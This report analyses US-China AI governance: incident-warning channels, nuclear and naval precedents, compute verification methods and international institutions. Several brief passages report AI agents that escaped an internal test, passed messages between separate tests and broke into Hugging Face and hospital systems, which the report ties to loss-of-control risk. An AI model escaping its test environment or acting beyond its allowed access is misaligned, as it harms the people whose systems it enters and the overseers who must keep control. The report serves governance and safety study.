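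Whether a warning comes at all may be better evidence. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. It believes that Washington would warn it within a day after 60 per cent of real accidents, and would send a false "accident" warning after 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. If a warning comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 7 per cent. If none comes, it rises to about 49 per cent. A working channel therefore makes silence look suspicious, which gives an honest government a reason to call. This works only while false warnings are rare, because Beijing would learn nothing from a warning if attackers sent false ones as often as honest governments sent real ones.

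A government might stay silent for several reasons. It may not know what happened, or not be sure. It may expect a demand for compensation, which an admission would make much easier to prove. It may not want a rival to learn that an American model can break into forty hospitals, or that American hospitals have the same fault. The company's lawyers and shareholders may also oppose disclosure. In a crisis, the government may be glad to have frightened its rival. And if its own spies had been using the same update server, a truthful account could expose them.

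If criminals in a third country had used a Chinese open-weight model, the problem would be worse, because its developer would have no record of the attack and Beijing would have no more to tell than anyone else. It's also unclear whether this would count as an incident involving one of China's models. The channel suits companies that run their own models and keep records, so at present it would probably get more information out of the United States than out of China. That gives Chinese negotiators a reason to favor it and American negotiators a reason to ask for something in return, such as help tracing attackers who use rented computers in China.

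### Chernobyl and the incidents at sea

Governments have faced late warnings before. A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation set off an alarm at a nuclear plant in Sweden, and the Soviet government admitted to an accident only that evening. By the end of September, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force in October.

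The convention answers several of the questions in the hospital case. A country must give notice "forthwith" if an accident has released or may release radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then whatever is known about the cause, the release and the weather. Each member names a contact point available at all hours. Members can notify each other directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

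Its record is mixed. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to hurt anyone, so staying silent had little consequence. Countries that do report accidents can also make mistakes. When a Slovenian reactor leaked coolant in 2008, officials promptly told neighbouring countries but used the wrong form, so Austria at first heard that it was a drill.

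Radiation reveals a nuclear accident even if the government responsible doesn't report it. Anyone with a filter can detect the radiation, and the mix of isotopes and the wind indicate where it came from. An AI agent that works through stolen accounts is much harder to trace, so a duty to report AI accidents would be easier to evade.

The other precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between two armed rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1960s their warships harassed each other constantly, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement did not require either side to give up any ships, but their ships had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from pointing guns at each other in mock attacks. Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead,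 of anything that would endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas.

Lynn-Jones (1985), in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, found that serious incidents became much rarer. Other things also changed in those years, so the agreement may not be the only cause, but both navies valued it enough to keep it going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. One reason it lasted is that naval officers met every year, mostly out of public view, to go over the past year's complaints. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations such as the one in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over where the Americans had a right to sail.

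The United States and China have a worse record. Their 1998 agreement on military consultations at sea contained few rules of conduct, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing treated answering the phone as a favour it could withhold to show displeasure. An AI channel would fail in the same way if it connected politicians, so it would do better to connect technical staff who deal with each other every week about minor matters. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues similarly that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis comes.

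The AI talks could also follow the naval agreement in setting a few rules of conduct, which they have not yet taken up. Each country could promise to keep hacking tests off networks connected to the other's hospitals and power stations, and to shut down a runaway agent on request while the two sides argue about whose it is. These rules would not slow research much, but they would be harder to keep than rules at sea because neither government controls its AI companies as fully as a navy controls its captains.

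### Safety research that rivals can share

Sharing research needs more trust, because a rival can't give back what it has learned. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine four risks of working with a rival on different kinds of safety research. Joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival most, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

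They find that research on verification, meaning ways for one country to check that another is keeping an agreement, carries relatively little of this risk. So does work on common protocols, such as agreed procedures for handling an incident. They are more cautious about building shared infrastructure and about evaluating models for dangerous abilities.

The caution about evaluations is a problem for Bessent's agenda, since testing advanced models is the first item on it. The risk depends largely on what the two sides exchange. A good test for biological danger contains questions that a weapons maker would want answered, and a technique that brings out a model's hidden hacking skill also makes the model better at hacking. By contrast, a country reveals very little by explaining how it isolates a test network, how many attempts it gives a model before concluding that it cannot do a task, or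 who has the authority to stop a test.

The accidents of July 2026 produced several lessons that rivals could safely share. OpenAI learned to watch for messages between separate tests, and the British institute learned to reconsider open internet access each time models improve. Knowing both lessons would make a Chinese laboratory less likely to accidentally release an agent into a hospital's computer systems, without helping it build better agents.

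There is a close parallel in nuclear history. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks, so that nobody could fire one without a code. In 1962 an American official described the idea in public, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. Locks would not make Soviet bombs more powerful, and Americans would be safer if no Soviet officer could launch one on his own. Sharing the details of the design would have been riskier, since they might have helped someone defeat the American locks.

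AI has fewer such clean cases. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety measure, but customers and generals also want that reliability. Governments could begin with what companies already publish, which reveals no secrets, and have their experts discuss how to apply it. For a follower with a small safety staff, this could help more than a new discovery.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

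In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bolder bargain, in which the leader in a technology shares its knowledge and the laggard gives up the dangerous race in return. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA inspectors, and the treaty entitles them to the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology.

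An earlier example shows why both sides might agree. Victory was worth 0, defeat −0.6 and disaster −1. A laggard that deployed its crude technology had a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, giving it an expected payoff of −0.4. If the leader's knowledge makes second place worth −0.3, the laggard does better by accepting the offer. If the leader values the outcomes in the same way, the laggard's gamble lowers the leader's expected payoff by 0.34, so the leader gains from the bargain as long as sharing lowers its payoff by less than that.

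Knowledge also makes cheating easier. If what the laggard has learned raises its chance of winning to 60 per cent, with the same 10 per cent risk of disaster, breaking the promise is worth −0.28, slightly better than keeping it. If a laggard caught cheating ends up with an ordinary defeat, inspectors need to catch only about one cheat in sixteen to make cheating worse than keeping the promise. They have to catch more if the knowledge the leader shares is more useful. If it raises the laggard's chance of winning to 80 per cent, they have to catch nearly one in three.

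The nuclear bargain has held in most countries but failed in India and North Korea. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In both cases the civilian and military uses of the technology had too much in common. The overlap may be even greater for general-purpose AI, because the same model file could serve both uses.

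China also seems unlikely to accept the role of laggard. Its developers are about three months behind, and its government would have to accept second place permanently on the word of a country that restricts its access to chips. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a share of the benefits once America has clearly won has the same problem, because China has no reason to accept before then and no way to make Washington keep its promise afterwards. The bargain looks more practical for countries far behind the frontier, which would give up a race they were not going to win and could get reliable access to AI in return.

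## How compliance could be checked

A state that limits its AI in return for a rival's promise to do the same needs to know whether the rival is keeping the promise. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Some verification does not need the other state's permission, such as photographing a building by satellite. The rest requires the other state to admit inspectors or install devices, which it will do only if the checks do not expose too many of its other secrets.

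### What a rival can find out today

| What to check | What a rival can learn without help | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and place of chips | Large data centres and most chip sales | Small sites and chips with no known owner |
| Size of a training run | A rough upper limit, from the size of the site | How many chips worked on one model, and for how long |
| What a model is used for | Public products | Military and internal uses |
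| Whether incidents are reported | Whether a known victim received a warning | Incidents that no outsider noticed |

Large data centres are the easiest to see. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing. Smaller sites are harder to identify because their cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But even a site near that limit could carry out a very large training run, since 10,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than a year.

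Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because an inspector who examined a drone closely enough to check its software would also learn how it operates in combat.

Incident reports are hard to check, because a government that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have hidden them. A government that had none cannot easily prove it.

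### Counting and locating chips

A registry would give each new AI chip a number at the factory and record every later sale and installation. This is practical because few companies make the parts. Only three make the fast memory that leading AI chips need.

Inspectors can then visit a data centre and compare the chips with the registry, which needs no new technology. A chip could also confirm its location by responding to a coded signal from a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from that place.

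Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three days if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, but nobody can rule out that a state has gathered a large number of them.

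Inspectors at a declared site also have to look for undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that an operator could keep them in a secret room or, during the visit, move them to an area the inspectors have already searched. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for inspecting suspicious sites that a state has not declared. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, although no member has ever made such a demand.

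A full registry would show rivals how much computing power a country has and where it is, which would help any rival planning sabotage. Armed forces would be especially reluctant to reveal this information. Harack and colleagues suggest research on containers of chips that inspectors would check and fit with monitors before the owner moved them to a secret location.

### Recording what the chips do

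Knowing where chips are does not reveal what they are computing. An operator could prove it by handing over its code, data and model weights, but these are exactly what a rival would like to steal. Harack and colleagues describe a way around this:

1. A device in the data centre computes a fingerprint of the code, data and weights that the chips use. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files, and nobody can work back from it to the files themselves.
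2. The operator gives the rival the fingerprints and declares what each job was.
3. The rival picks some of the jobs, and the operator brings the original files to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints, test whether the job obeyed the rules, and release only the result.

The rival can also keep its tests secret, so that the operator cannot prepare a model to pass them. The rival does not have to check every job. If the operator splits a forbidden training run into 1,000 small jobs, a rival that checks a random three in every thousand jobs has a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one of them.

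Both countries have to trust the recording device. Building it into the AI chip would give the clearest view, but nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei. A separate device could use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect or make together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing it on a data centre's link to the outside world, so that inspectors could watch one connection instead of thousands of chips.

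Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install separate devices after as little as several months of focused work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they expect that cheats will be able to get around both kinds of device until researchers solve several open problems, such as how to prove from network traffic that a cluster ran only the job its operator declared.

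Some of the technology already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), by the Oxford report's lead author, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. They inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. This kind of exchange can use confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that hides data while the chip works on it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against American or Chinese government hackers.

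Honest operators will also trigger alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, notes that inspectors cannot tell from a mismatched fingerprint whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a software error. Faults are common. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let a cheat blame the equipment. Before relying on the system, the two sides would need to find out how often honest data centres produce errors.

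Even a well-designed record reveals some information. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that the timing of computing jobs could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. A rival could also store the records and learn more from them later with better AI.

### Finding hidden sites

Electricity use could reveal sites too small to spot by satellite. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They draw this power day and night, but most businesses use much less when they close. A careful cheat would therefore hide the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business.

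Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could conceal 16 chips in this way. A cheat who wanted to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations within two years would need about 130 such sites. Inspecting roughly 2,600 randomly chosen sites a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these over the two years. US workplace-safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year.

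This is encouraging for a government looking for a rule-breaking company on its own territory. It is much less useful against a government that hides its own programme, because Parshall assumes the electricity records are honest. That government would also have to let foreigners into thousands of factories and offices.

A state could hide data centers where inspectors are unlikely to go, such as on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers this possible but unlikely. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and these ships can be tracked. If the hardware failed as often as Meta's, it would also need constant repairs or a great many spare parts. A data center underground or disguised as a factory would be easier to run.

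Every hidden site needs electricians, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects to people who report financial crimes. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who exposed a secret state programme could go to prison, so Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. International inspectors could also interview researchers.

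These methods could start soon because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues point out that the methods' success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. The methods also expose secrets less predictably than a device does, since a whistleblower may reveal a company's best ideas along with evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues would therefore keep whistleblowers' reports private and limit them to breaches of the agreement.

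### A hidden programme at four sites

Suppose a state hides a programme at four sites, and each has a 20 per cent chance of discovery in a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four stay hidden that year is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. The chance that someone finds at least one is therefore about 59 per cent. Over two years it rises to 1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 83 per cent.

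But one security service probably hides all four sites, using the same cover story and the same false electricity records. Suppose its methods are equally likely to be good or poor, and each site's yearly chance of discovery is 5 per cent if they are good and 35 per cent if they are poor. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one site is now about 50 per cent in one year and 65 per cent in two. The second year adds less because a programme that has survived the first is probably well hidden. After a year without a discovery, the chance that the service's methods are good has risen from 50 to 82 per cent.

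Different methods of checking compliance can share a weakness. A government that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach the people whom inspectors interview. It is therefore better to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as a recording device and a whistleblower programme, than to add another way of questioning the same staff.

How much detection is enough depends on what the cheat stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard rule from the theory of inspections, by which cheating pays only if the chance of getting caught is below

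gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

With an 83 per cent chance of detection, the gain from cheating has to be about five times the penalty to make the risk worthwhile, but with a 65 per cent chance it has to be only about twice as large. Even the higher chance might not deter a government that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world. Inspectors could still warn its rivals if they find the programme before the model is fully trained.

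### Better algorithms and smaller secrets

If algorithms become ten times as efficient, work that used to take 10<sup>26</sup> operations will take 10<sup>25</sup>. By Parshall's estimates, a cheat with 16 chips at each site would then need 13 sites instead of about 130, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year instead of 2,600. A project that once needed 100,000 chips would need 10,000, about the fewest that satellites can reliably find.

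This would take about two years at today's pace, which Parshall puts at a tripling of efficiency each year. It would take nearly six if an agreement slowed efficiency gains to 50 per cent a year. An agreement could keep lowering its limit on training runs, but inspectors would then have to check more and more ordinary computing. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

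States could also restrict research on algorithms, but this would be even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that about half of the advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But researchers need more chips to learn whether an idea works in a large model, so a ban might slow progress even if many small experiments went undetected.

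### Uranium can be measured, software can be copied

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of a physical substance to measure. A simple bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and IAEA inspectors can weigh a plant's uranium and compare the result with its records. They can also tell from the enrichment level whether the uranium is suited to a reactor or a bomb, since most reactor fuel is enriched to less than 5 per cent and bombs generally use about 90 per cent. Tiny particles on a wall can reveal nuclear work that a government has denied.

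Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied without limit, so an inspector who watches an operator delete the file cannot know whether another copy exists. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and in one respect they are easier to control, because far fewer countries can make advanced chips than can mine uranium. But a chip that trains a forbidden model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions, and it keeps no trace of earlier work, so inspectors would need a continuous record of how chips are used. They would also have to act before training finishes, because seizing the chips afterwards would not take back the model.

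Nuclear inspection was not reliable even though uranium can be measured. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb.

### Ready within years, or never admitted?

Harack and colleagues think a robust system for checking data centres is possible within a few years if the main governments want one. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread across small sites. Chatham House thinks enforceable limits are politically unworkable for now, because Washington has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty and Beijing cannot accept outside access to model weights and training.

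Both views could be right, since one is about what engineers can build and the other is about what governments will accept, though the first could affect the second. Fingerprints and a neutral data centre are meant to check a training run without giving outsiders the weights. If they worked, they would address much of Beijing's objection as Chatham House describes it. But each country would still have to let the other's engineers examine the recording devices, and better devices would not give Washington a reason to want limits.

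The history of nuclear talks supports both sides. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not scientific findings. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspectors. But in 1987, after verification methods had improved and the Soviet Union had a new leader, the two countries agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. The US Secretary of State, George Shultz, told Congress that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

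Daley worries that better monitoring could make agreement harder. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, opponents of the agreement will point to the remaining doubt, and satisfying them will require more intrusive inspections. He recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate a treaty.

Rival countries could test monitoring equipment together without revealing much. Each could fit recording devices in a small data centre that holds no secrets and invite the other's engineers to try to fool the devices. Bucknall and colleagues recall a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, a treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force, 16 years after the two countries had signed it.

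## Other states and international institutions

A well-verified agreement between the United States and China would protect other countries only as a side effect. If the two promised to keep hacking tests away from each other's hospitals, a runaway AI agent could still shut down a hospital in Nairobi without either country breaking the agreement. Kenya would have trouble getting included because it builds no frontier models and so has no similar promise to offer in return.

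### What a state without frontier models can do

Other states can align with one side. Britain has tied itself to American companies, and in September 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States. Three months later, American officials suspended work on the deal over trade disputes. An ally gets investment and perhaps earlier access to the best models, but its larger partner can threaten to withhold both over something unrelated.

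Other governments avoid choosing sides. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China's leadership in July 2026, when his country joined Beijing's new AI organisation. In September he signed an appeal for AI controls alongside the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia.

A state can also build its own capacity. Most cannot afford to train frontier models. Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future training run could cost $100 billion. Learning to test models costs far less. Britain committed £100 million over two years, several hundred times less than that projection, to the institute that became AISI. The institute gives ministers evidence that does not come from the companies themselves, but it relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. Smaller countries can split the expense, as Britain and Norway began to do in November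 2026 with the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers computing, defence and AI security.

Very few countries can take a third route and supply a scarce input. The Netherlands has ASML, which in theory gives the Dutch government a veto over much of the AI industry. But ASML's machines contain American parts, so the US government can threaten the company too, and the Dutch have lost sales because of an American policy.

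States can bargain as a group. Suppose that testing a model to one country's standards would cost a company $50 million, but the country's market is worth only $20 million to it, so the company stays out. If ten such countries adopt the same test, their markets are worth $200 million together, and the company will pay for the test. However, each country has to accept a standard it might not have chosen, and the group can act only as quickly as its members can agree.

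Finland and Norway organised the broadest recent joint attempt to control frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was signed by leaders of 20 countries, including Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and by the president of the European Commission. They call for mandatory testing before deployment and want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain levels of capability. Neither the United States nor China signed. The text does not specify what the signatories would do if companies ignored them, so they have yet to use the market power that makes such a group useful.

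Finally, a state can rely on open-weight models, as Singapore did when it used Chinese weights for Sea-Lion. This is cheap, but the state must secure the model itself, and it still needs chips. The United States now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, among other countries, so Singapore still depends on American approval.

Most countries will combine these options. Singapore signed the appeal, tests models with other governments and uses open weights. The poorest countries have less choice because they have no scarce input and little money for testing. Joining a group is probably their best way to get a say over risks, and open weights are their easiest way to get the technology.

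### What the institutions can require

| Institution | Members | What it can require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Nothing |
| Summits since Bletchley | Countries and companies the host invites | Nothing, since promises are voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | No announced power over models or companies |
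| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | Companies must supply information and give access to models; states must help enforce the law |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 states | Nothing yet on autonomous weapons |

The UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, shortly before the first Global Dialogue was due to meet in Geneva. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

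The panel then examined the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that researchers had long considered dangerous in combination: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in the incident. It concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

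The panel did this useful work within two months of OpenAI's admission. A government with no AI experts of its own can now cite an assessment that did not come from the United States, China or a company. But the panel cannot make a company open its records. It also faces conflicting demands. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and that a panel loses its authority if it leans too far either way.

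The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration on AI's risks. At Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety policies. France hosted the next meeting, which it called an "action" summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India held an "impact" summit in February 2026. The names reflected a wider agenda, which now included spreading AI's benefits as well as preventing disasters. This brought in more countries but left less time for safety.

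China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, whose founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. Its founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Few governments would object to that aim, and the organisation is too new to have results. Members are probably attracted mainly by access to Chinese technology and training. If the organisation does provide that access, China will gain influence over its members' choices even without formal power.

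The network of safety institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name, is more technical. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance on evaluating models. Common methods matter because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if one gives it more attempts or better tools.

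### The EU's powers over companies

Unlike the other measures in this list, the AI Act has penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

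The office may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be its point of contact. Yicai also quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the law through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog.

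Even a fully staffed office could only partly protect Europeans. If it banned a closed model, the company could block European customers, but banning an open-weight model would not stop a criminal abroad from using it against a European hospital. The law also excludes military uses. The EU therefore has influence over companies that want European customers, but little over a foreign government's projects.

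Other countries could increase that influence by copying the law. Chatham House sees little sign of this and says many potential imitators have moved away from strict rules or towards deals with Washington or Beijing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking a global safety agreement despite American resistance.

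### The talks on autonomous weapons

Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have spent more than ten years discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026 they again failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

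Instead, a group of experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss chairman called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts now have a text to produce, but the same two governments can block it again when it is finished.

The 98 states could go ahead without them. After the convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban in Ottawa the next year. More than 160 countries eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same weakness, because the countries most able to build the weapons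 would stay out and their neighbours would hesitate to disarm.

### Everyone, or the few who can act?

Supporters of universal bodies argue that everyone should have a say in preventing an AI disaster because everyone may suffer from one. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres says that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". There is also a practical reason to include every country, since a careless developer could set up in any of them and a government is more likely to enforce rules it helped to write.

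Supporters of small clubs reply that a handful of countries and companies create most of the risk and have the engineers and models, so they can reduce it soonest. They add that a small group can share sensitive test results more safely than 193 governments could.

The most ambitious recent club met in Paris on 9 November 2026. Nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It commits the developers to disclosing their models' known risks and to having ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test. The signatories also want clearer rules on who is responsible when harm crosses borders.

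However, the developers support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or any Chinese company. The main reason to form a small group is to bring together those who create the risk, and the Paris group leaves most of them out.

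### Who should decide whether a model is safe to release?

At present the developer usually decides whether to release a model, subject to its own government's requirements. If states gave that decision to an international body with only a few members, the body could approve releases that are bad for the world as a whole. Suppose a release would bring the members a benefit of 20 but carry a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do 120 of harm to them and 150 to everyone else. The members would approve it because their expected loss is only 12, but the expected loss for the whole world is 27, which is more than the benefit.

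A universal body can also reject a release that would benefit the world as a whole. Suppose the release is worth another 10 to the countries outside the club. The world now gains 30 and expects to lose 27, so the release is worthwhile. But the outsiders gain only 10 and expect to lose 15, so they will refuse if they have the most votes. If the club paid them 6 to agree, both groups would be better off. A universal body might therefore do more good by settling compensation than by voting on each model.

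Consensus works even worse than voting. The developer's own government can always let a release go ahead if blocking it requires every member to object, and one hostile government can stop a release that needs everyone's approval. Even if 128 friendly governments decide independently and each is 99 per cent likely to agree, the chance that they all agree is only about 28 per cent. They would also have to decide quickly, because a rival may publish the weights of a similar model about three months later.

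Dividing the decision makes more sense. A small group of testers with full access can best judge how likely a model is to cause a disaster, because that is a technical question. The people who would bear the risk should decide how much is acceptable, so a wider body has a better claim to set the limit. The developer's home government would have to enforce that limit, since no one else can stop a company before release. This would still depend on Washington and Beijing accepting a limit that other countries had helped to set, which neither is close to doing. Testing would also have to start well before release, or it would miss accidents like those of July.

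### Does rivalry empty agreements of content?

Chatham House argues that the contest between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance. When everyone must agree, negotiators weaken a text until no major power objects to signing it. The talks on autonomous weapons fit this description well. Chatham House thinks a substantial system may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating.

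Weak international forums have sometimes prepared the way for strong treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little of countries beyond researching the ozone layer and sharing information, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding cuts. This is encouraging, though people remember such cases more readily than the forums that never led to a strong treaty. The UN's climate panel, which resembles its AI panel, has published respected reports since 1990, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half over that time.

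Chernobyl is consistent with both views. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on what governments should tell each other after a nuclear accident, but they had little effect at first. The accident the following year made governments willing to sign an agreement. Because negotiators could base the Early Notification Convention on the guidelines, it was ready to sign before that willingness faded.

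For AI, the equivalent would be an agreed definition of a serious incident, a list of people to call and a standard form for reporting the facts. The Paris signatories have said they see value in classifying incidents the same way. They could do that work without the United States or China, and offer the result to both after the next accident.
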